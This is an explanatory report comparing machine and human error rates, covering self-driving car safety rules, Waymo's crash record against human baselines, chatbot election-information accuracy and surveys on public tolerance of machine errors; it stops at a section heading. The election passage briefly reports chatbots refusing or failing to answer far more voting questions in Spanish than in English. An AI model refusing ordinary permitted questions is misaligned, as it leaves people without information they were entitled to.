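"Careful and competent" can still describe drivers of very different ability. The department reports that, for automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority has in mind a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That is a much higher standard than being among the safest 90% of drivers. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone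 they consulted agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise their opinions differed.

### What one average hides

A machine can have fewer accidents than people do and still cause more deaths. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 minor crashes and 10 fatal ones over some distance, and self-driving cars have 500 minor crashes and 15 fatal ones over the same distance. The self-driving cars have about half as many crashes overall, but 50% more fatal ones. Counting only deaths avoids this problem, but deaths are so rare that a small fleet can drive for years without producing enough data for a useful estimate.

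An average can also improve while one group of people becomes less safe. If human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, and self-driving cars injure 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians, total injuries fall by 30% but injuries to pedestrians rise by 50%. People who never chose to ride in the new cars would bear the extra risk. Under the British draft principles, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The German commission is stricter about a car that can't avoid a crash. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. That rule doesn't settle how officials should judge the statistics of a whole fleet.

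Machines can make fewer errors than people overall and still make errors that people would not. Self-driving cars remove the risk of drunk driving, but they may fail to recognise an overturned lorry that any sober driver would see. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths, and that self-driving cars would prevent 60 of these but cause 20 others that an attentive driver would have avoided. The total would fall to 60, including the 20 new deaths. The number of new errors may also vary more from year to year. Cars with the same software share its flaws, so a change in road markings that leads one car to make an error could lead thousands to make it on the same day, and nobody could predict this from the previous year's average.

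### Measuring how often people make mistakes

To compare a machine with people, we need to know the human error rate, which is often less certain than the machine's. The two estimates of the road death rate given earlier differ by a factor of three, even though fatal accidents are among the hardest to overlook.

Minor accidents are easier to miss. A driver who scrapes a parked car may tell nobody, while a self-driving car's sensors can record every bump. If people and machines each have 10 minor crashes per million miles but people report only five, the machines will look twice as dangerous. The Department for Transport acknowledges that its statistics may not cover the full range of collisions. It also says that problems with data from some police forces have made local comparisons unreliable, which matters for a self-driving service that operates in only one city.

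In other jobs, experts disagree about what counts as a mistake. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, gives a factory example in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*. Two people look at pictures of phones and mark the scratched ones. If the first person's answers are treated as correct and the second disagrees about one phone in ten, measured human accuracy is 90%. A program that scores 91% will count as better than human, although it may only have learned the first person's habits.

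Ng recommends finding out why the two disagree before trying to beat the 90%. Perhaps both ignore scratches shorter than 1 mm and report those longer than 3 mm, but are inconsistent about those in between. If they settle on a cut-off of 1.5 mm, they will agree more often and human accuracy will rise, although neither has become better at seeing scratches. The problem is smaller when there is independent evidence of the truth, such as a biopsy that confirms what a doctor saw on an X-ray. Without such evidence, a figure like Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would be more informative alongside the rate at which two doctors agree.

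People and machines may also handle cases of different difficulty. Suppose that doctors make a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 routine prescription renewals and in 10 of every 1,000 complicated ones, and that a tenth of renewals are complicated. Their overall rate is 1.9 per 1,000. Software that handles only routine renewals and makes 1.5 harmful mistakes per 1,000 makes 50% more than doctors do on the same cases, yet its rate is lower than their overall rate. If the software takes over all the routine renewals, the doctors' rate rises to 10 per 1,000 because they handle only complicated ones, which makes the software look even safer by comparison.

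The bias can also favour human drivers. A robotaxi that operates on crowded city streets will probably have more minor collisions per mile than the national average for human drivers, which includes long motorway journeys.

### Is a 14% error rate bad?

Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with questions that voters often type into Google. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact.

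The 14% error rate doesn't show whether chatbots left voters better or worse informed, though it sounds high for questions with definite answers, such as when registration closes. That depends on whom voters would have asked instead, and Gardner gives no figure for people answering the same questions. Suppose that election clerks get 2% of them wrong and voters' neighbours get 25% wrong (both figures are invented). A voter who asks a chatbot instead of a clerk is then seven times as likely to get a wrong answer, while one who would otherwise have asked a neighbour is less likely to get one.

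The overall figure also hides large differences between the tools. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Gardner judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The tools gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. That 14% is separate from the overall error rate. A refusal may send a voter to a better source or leave them with nothing.

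The error rate also depends on what counts as a mistake and how the test is run. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a nonprofit's study that counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones, and found problems with nearly a third of answers. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

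A fair comparison would ask chatbots, clerks and neighbours the same questions in the same week, without telling graders which answers came from people. Graders would also need a rule for scoring a clerk who offers to check and call back. If that counts as a correct answer, a chatbot that links to the election office's website arguably deserves some credit too.

### What the official texts require

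The German commission's 2017 rules, which are recommendations, not law, would let officials license automated driving only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission calls this "a positive balance of risks". The comparison is with human driving in general, including drunk driving, so the self-driving car in the invented example would pass if enough risky drivers switched to it. But under another of the commission's rules, the technology should prevent accidents "wherever this is practically possible", which comes close to the reasonably practicable standard. A car safer than human drivers would still break that rule if its maker had left out a practical precaution.

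The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The system must be "free of unreasonable risks" and must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex offers two models for deciding which collisions are preventable. One is a hypothetical competent and careful driver who avoids collisions only by braking. When another car starts to move into the lane, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, about three quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 metres before it starts to slow down. Any crash this driver would have avoided counts as preventable, so the automated system must avoid it too.

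This human baseline is exact, and engineers can apply it in a simulator without crash statistics. According to the annex, an automated system may be able to avoid some crashes that the imaginary driver could not, and the regulation requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can without causing another. But *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the models cover only three types of event on motorways. A car could react faster than the imaginary driver in all three and still misread a situation that no real driver would find difficult.

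On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft that the Department for Transport quotes requires a system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft from the UN commission behind the rules, treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and the guidance doesn't presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with different imaginary drivers and both comply. Manufacturers also have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026).

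Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety to be "better as a result of the use of authorised automated vehicles". The car in the invented example fails the first aim because it crashes more often than the 900 safer drivers, and it achieves the second only if enough risky drivers switch to it. Self-driving taxis that were as safe as careful drivers would meet the first aim, but they could miss the second if they drew many people away from trains, because the extra driving could cause more deaths.

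The government has to turn these aims into a statement of safety principles, and officials can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government expects to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

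The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that setting one would delay cars that are expected to save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because trials in Britain will be too small to show for some years whether a company has met it. The rule of three supports this, since a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more than one person per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 60 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year.

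Officials would instead look for the behaviour of a good driver. The ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with other road users. When a company compares its cars with people, it should use data from similar places and circumstances, and from drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles as a group will be as safe as such drivers. A driving test relies on a similar inference, which works reasonably well for people because the examiner can assume abilities the test doesn't cover. Someone who can park, signal and watch for cyclists will almost certainly recognise an overturned lorry. The inference is weaker for a machine, which may do everything the examiner checks and fail at something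 the examiner would never think to check. As a later check, the Act requires the government to report each year on how self-driving vehicles are performing on the road.

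## What does the robotaxi record show about machine and human error rates?

Robotaxis have now driven enough miles in American cities for researchers to judge them by their crashes. Their record provides the largest public comparison of machine and human error in a dangerous task.

In 2016, *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles to demonstrate their safety. By its best-known estimate, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) put the human rate at about one death per 100 million miles. The 275 million figure follows from the rule of three, using a slightly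 more exact rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes RAND's use of the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little with 44 deaths but a lot with two or three.

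By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo (2026) estimated in September that they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published its own comparison in July. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance, the reduction was between 60% and 75%.

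### Building the human baseline

A fair comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates has to adjust one or the other, because the two groups report different things. Until June 2025, federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, while people often fail to report even injuries. Waymo reported 372 driverless incidents in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, or about 7.4 per million miles. Without adjustment, that rate is 83% higher than the 4.06 per million miles in police records for human drivers.

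To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo mainly adjusts the human crash rate. It counts crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, because people report these more often than scrapes. It takes the human rate from police records in the counties where its cars drive, excluding freeways. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crowded areas have more crashes. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo.

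Teoh and colleagues reduced the robotaxi figures and left the human figures unadjusted. They read the companies' descriptions of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted only the incidents where they answered "yes" or "maybe", which were 64 of Waymo's 372. Their human baseline covers everyone driving in each urban area, again excluding freeways.

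Both methods rest on judgements that could be wrong. Without the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's 82% would fall to about 74%. The main risk in the IIHS study is that it rejected crashes that people would have reported. Across all companies, 16% of the incidents it rejected had some police involvement. Counting the same share of Waymo's rejected incidents would raise its total from 64 crashes to about 113, which is still 44% below the human rate.

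The mix of cities barely affects the IIHS result. Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers crash more often than in the other three cities, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### Why the cities differ

The two comparisons agree much less about individual cities.

| City | Waymo's comparison: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS study: crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–2024 |
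|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | Not covered |
| All | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The 3% increase in Austin comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. Two crashes over that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the IIHS figure for Austin is too imprecise to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 expected under its human baseline.

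The disagreement about San Francisco is more serious, because it concerns how dangerous human drivers are. Waymo's baseline there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo's baseline reflects the busy streets its cars use, while the IIHS area also includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

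The IIHS baseline for San Francisco is questionable because official estimates of human driving in the area rose by 29% in 2024 while the number of crashes fell slightly, which cut the human crash rate by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the city's weak result may also reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report.

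Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers even when the figures least favourable to it are combined. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars, while the IIHS counts 0.28. For human drivers, Waymo uses a rate of 3.77, while the overall IIHS rate is 1.49. Comparing 0.67 with 1.49 gives Waymo 55% fewer injury crashes, or 47% fewer in San Francisco alone. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only the injuries in police files for human drivers. The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the baseline.

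### What critics dispute

Streetsblog USA objects that human drivers set a standard that is "way too low". Teoh and colleagues partly agree, writing that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo's own testing uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but the company lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

Even so, the reductions are large enough that Waymo's cars may also be safer than careful drivers. In the invented example of the 900 safer drivers, careful people crashed at two thirds of the average rate. A car that crashes at 32% of the average rate would crash about half as often as they do, though real careful drivers may be safer than those in the example. Waymo also cites a study, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with recent models, which have better safety equipment. Over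 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of those newer cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

A second dispute concerns empty cars. A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty. Someone was injured in 66% of the crashes involving human-driven cars and 28% of those involving driverless cars, but the driverless rate rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes an injury.

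This weakens the injury comparison, but it can't explain the whole result. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. The 68% figure in the IIHS study also includes crashes that hurt nobody. Putting fewer people at risk is arguably a real benefit, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic.

Critics and supporters also argue about fault, but both comparisons count every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was probably the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Some crashes were plainly Waymo's responsibility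 but weren't driving errors. In Austin, a front wheel came off a moving car and the passenger suffered a minor injury, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.

Such reviews rely on the companies' own crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. The same text might also mislead a human reader.

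The recorded points of contact avoid this problem, and they still favour the machines. In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one hits and the other is hit, so human drivers as a group hit and are hit equally often. In Jang's data, which cover every company, the automated car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. Abrupt braking could cause other drivers to hit robotaxis more often, which would make this ratio look better than it should. But in the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended each other, although with only 13 such crashes, chance could explain the difference.

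Waymo's remaining injury crashes are mostly of this kind. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the human baseline, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Software can prevent most of its intersection crashes by never running a red light, but it can do less to prevent a driver who is looking at a phone from hitting the car from behind.

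### Deaths

Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a page from a Texas injury law firm, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a collision. Initial reports did not blame it.
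- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, according to the company. A second vehicle then hit the rider.
- In Dallas in August 2026, police said, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he came into contact with an empty Waymo. The company put its car's speed at about 5 miles per hour.

Only the San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the 271 million miles, which end in June 2026.

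Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, based on the rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles that NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, estimates for 2025. Figures for the first half of 2026 hardly change this result. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.02, and NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12.

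Waymo's apparent small advantage, two fatal crashes against three deaths, is based on comparing different things. One crash can kill several people, and it can also involve several drivers, each of whom has then been in a fatal crash. Waymo's figure counts its involvement in fatal crashes, so it should be compared with how often human drivers are involved in fatal crashes, whether or not they were at fault.

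The IIHS data contain that figure. Human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Over 271 million miles that comes to about six, against Waymo's two. If Waymo's cars were exactly as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, the chance of two or fewer would be

e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 6%

This is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a single crash more or less would change the result a lot. With one fatal crash instead of two, the chance would have been under 2%, and with three it would have been 15%. The expected figure of six is also rough, because it comes from earlier years and leaves out Atlanta. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison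 for them.

Counting only the crashes that a Waymo car caused wouldn't settle the matter either. If investigators cleared the cars in both crashes, and human drivers are at fault in half of the fatal crashes they are involved in (an invented share), Waymo would have caused no fatal crashes where human drivers would be expected to cause three. A fleet no better than people would still cause none about 5% of the time.

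Serious injuries are the closest substitute for deaths as a measure of safety. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. Deaths may not have fallen by as much. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe are presumably two of those three, whereas only about one in ten such crashes among human drivers would be fatal. Three crashes are far too few to establish or rule out that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly.

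Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a large reduction in deaths plausible, but the study included only crashes that people caused, so it doesn't measure the risk of crashes that only a machine would cause.

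### New cities, new software and other companies

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not operated. For instance, the five cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where mistakes happen at much higher speeds. When Waymo enters a new city, its record elsewhere is a good reason to expect a low crash rate, but the first half-million miles there will provide as little evidence as they did in Austin.

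Waymo's record also pools miles from many versions of the software, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. The fleet is growing so fast that small groups are becoming less of a problem for injury data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how insurers should set prices when a robotaxi's operating area changes, gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. The cars therefore drove another 100 million miles in the next six months, or about 17 million a month.

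At that pace, a new version that matched Waymo's usual rate would have about 11 injury crashes in its first month, and one that matched the human rate would have about 63, so the company would notice the difference within weeks. A higher rate of fatal crashes could take longer to notice, because a version three times as likely as human drivers to be in one would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting through the month without any.

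Other companies are even harder to judge, because most don't publish how far their cars drive. Reyes counted 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file from June 2025 to July 2026, and Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them. The file doesn't include mileage, so this count can't show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than its competitors' cars.

Jang gets around the missing mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, rather than their crash rates. A much smaller share of the automated cars' crashes involved a single vehicle or a car turning across another's path. But a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix of crashes as them, so this method can't show that a fleet is safe.

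Some of Waymo's competitors have had worse safety records. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have been reported to the police, but without Cruise's mileage they couldn't say whether its cars were safer than human drivers. They want regulators to make every company report its miles by month and location. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also calls for better federal monitoring, and describes Waymo's cars as safer than people only "on a limited scale".

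## Do people accept fewer errors from machines than from humans?

People are stricter with machines than with humans on some measures and not on others. Researchers have studied the error rate people say they would accept, the blame they assign after an accident, their trust after they see a mistake, and what they choose in practice. The same person can insist that a medical AI make half as many mistakes as a doctor and lose trust in it after one wrong answer, but still blame the doctor when both miss a tumour and ask a chatbot about a rash.

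### Error rates in medicine

The most direct evidence comes from a hospital in Copenhagen. Its radiology department had spent almost a year preparing to use an AI tool that looks for arthritis in knee X-rays, and the tool got its first patient wrong. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe their surprise at how sceptical the team became. At a staff meeting in February 2022, they asked what error rate was acceptable on such X-rays for radiologists and radiographers, and then for an AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from their colleagues and 6.8% from the AI.

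In an earlier check against experts, the tool made errors in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%. The staff's limit for people was therefore close to their actual error rate, while the limit for AI would have ruled out a tool that performed about as well as people.

The study was an informal phone poll whose respondents included secretaries and administrators. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have prompted them to give a different number for AI. The result also depends heavily on Lenskjold and colleagues' decision to exclude a forty-fifth participant, who accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3, and a rough recalculation from the published figures suggests that the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

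In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) asked 632 eye, skin and imaging specialists and trainees in Australia and New Zealand how good an AI would have to be. Of these, 64.1% wanted software that screens people for disease to outperform the average specialist. More respondents, 80.1%, wanted the same of software that advises a specialist on a diagnosis, even though the specialist could catch its mistakes. Almost a third of the imaging specialists wanted the advisory software to beat the best specialist in their field.

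Those demands may be less strict than they look. Screening software that only matches the average specialist still saves specialists time, but advice at that level is of little use to a doctor who is already that good. The doctors also weren't asked what standard they would set for a new human colleague, so the survey can't show that they hold machines to a stricter one. The answers date from 2019, and 5% to 20% of each professional college's members replied.

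Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where an AI was already helping to read breast scans. The women were far more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from the AI. They felt that it was human to make mistakes, but most expected technology in healthcare to make none, and some asked why anyone would introduce it if it made any. Two of them reasoned that a flaw in the software could affect every woman it screens, while a radiologist who has a bad day misses only a few cases.

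The women still said they would not opt out of screening that used AI, and they trusted the hospital to have checked it. These sixteen volunteers had high trust in Swedish healthcare and can't represent patients in general, but their answers show that some people can hold a machine to a stricter standard and still agree to use it.

A more recent study, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease…* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026), found almost no preference for humans. The researchers asked readers of a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of deciding whether a patient with an eye disease needs more treatment. The options differed in whether a person or an AI read the scan first, how often the reading was wrong (5%, 10% or 20%), how soon the result arrived, and whether a second reader checked it. The researchers used rankings from 181 people, most of whom had macular disease,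 to calculate how much each feature affected people's preferences.

| Feature | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 34.4% |
| Whether a second reader checks the result | 33.6% |
| Speed | 21.1% |
| Whether a person or an AI reads the scan first | 10.9% |

Even the 10.9% overstates the average preference for a human, probably because some respondents preferred a person, others preferred the AI, and the two groups largely cancelled out. On average, respondents valued having a human read the scan first about as much as cutting the error rate by 0.15 percentage points. They wanted the result checked, and valued an AI checker nearly as much as a human one.

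About half the people who started the survey didn't finish it, and several found the ranking too hard. The analysis also assumes that each feature counts separately, so it can't show whether a 20% error rate seems worse when it comes from an AI. But respondents didn't rank the AI options lower as a group, as they would have if they had strongly resented AI errors.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies posed the question. The Danish poll and the Swedish interviews asked people to compare errors by humans with errors by machines, which encourages them to think about the difference. The ranking task had people weigh that difference against accuracy and speed, and it hardly mattered to them.

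### How safe a self-driving car has to be

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how safe a technology needs to be from the risks people already accepted. He estimated that, for similar benefits, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them. Starr assumed that society had already found a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, points out that by this reasoning people should accept self-driving cars once they are as safe as ordinary ones.

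In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly instead. They found that people are less willing to accept a risk that seems new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic. Their respondents also wanted motor vehicles, a familiar risk, to be several times safer than they were. A self-driving car is new and its passengers can't control it, so this research would predict a stricter standard for it even if nobody were prejudiced against machines.

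Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure that standard with a survey of 499 people in China. They asked one group about human-driven cars and another about self-driving cars. Each group saw a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether each was acceptable. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers to find the death rate that a given share of the group would accept, then compared the two groups. The comparison implied that respondents wanted self-driving cars to be between four and five times as safe as human-driven ones.

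Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and got a factor of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, the factor was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both. According to Waymo's own comparison, its robotaxis already have five to six times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they would meet the demand on injuries. There is still too little data to tell whether they would meet the demand on deaths.

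But the same respondents also rejected the current level of risk from human drivers. Half of the South Koreans would accept at most one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but the country's real rate was more than eight times that. In China the real rate was about 90 times the most that half the respondents would accept. These people presumably still crossed roads and rode in cars. The risk people call acceptable in a survey can therefore be far lower than the risk they live with, whether it comes from humans or machines.

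The factor of four or five also depends on the method. Suppose that each tenfold cut in the death rate wins over another 20% of people (an invented figure). If 14% fewer people accept self-driving cars than accept human-driven ones at the same death rate, the self-driving cars would have to be five times safer to close the gap. A moderate difference in attitude produces a large ratio because people's answers change so little with the death rate.

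In a follow-up in South Korea, the researchers asked students to rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable they found the risk of a taxi ride. A self-driving taxi as safe as the average human driver scored 4.0, compared with 4.6 for a human-driven taxi. When other students read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, it also scored 4.6. The team takes this as confirmation of the factor of five. The result is consistent with that factor, but they didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which might have scored just as well. Students still reported more fear of the safer self-driving taxi than of the human-driven one.

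In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that Americans are also strict with self-driving cars because most think they drive better than average. In a representative sample, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Someone who believes that has little safety reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than average. In another sample, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

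Shariff and colleagues compared these demands with what people ask of human drivers. In their last study, with about 1,900 online participants, people wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, on average, and a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79%. They asked somewhat more of the machine, but most of their demand for above-average safety applied to human drivers too.

Half of the participants had first read that people tend to overrate themselves, including as drivers. They rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower than the other participants rated theirs, and they required less safety from human taxi drivers. But they required just as much from self-driving taxis, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for the standard people set for machines. Other factors may contribute, such as the lack of control or the feeling of betrayal when a safety product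 causes harm. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment on betrayal in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of itself causing harm.

These driving studies all predate large robotaxi services, and nearly all participants were imagining a car they had never ridden in. The studies also mix voluntary and imposed risks, which Starr distinguished. Shariff's respondents could refuse the ride, while the self-driving group in the Chinese and South Korean surveys had to imagine a future in which such cars did all the everyday driving, which is closer to an imposed risk. Some of the factor of four or five may reflect that difference.

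### Who gets the blame

Experiments on blame give less support to the idea that people are harder on machines. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about imaginary cars with two drivers, one to steer and one to step in if something went wrong. Each driver could be a person or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian.

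In one version, the car was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed that driver, the only one to make a mistake, about equally whether it was a person or a machine. The average blame scores were 53 for people and 50 for machines, a difference that chance could explain.

In the other version, both drivers made a mistake, the first by heading for the pedestrian and the second by doing nothing. Participants blamed the person more than the machine. A machine that was steering scored 57 when a person supervised it and 68 when another machine did. Having a fallible human involved seems to have drawn blame away from the machine, although participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

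Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry. Much of the press coverage focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this.

This is good evidence against a general tendency to blame machines more, but it applies best to cars that still have a driver, because a robotaxi has nobody on board to share the blame. When a fully automated car made the mistake in the experiments, it and its manufacturer got an average score of 76, compared with 49 to 60 when a person shared control.

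The experiments also cover one crash at a time, while a robotaxi company has to answer for every crash its cars cause.

### Trust after a mistake

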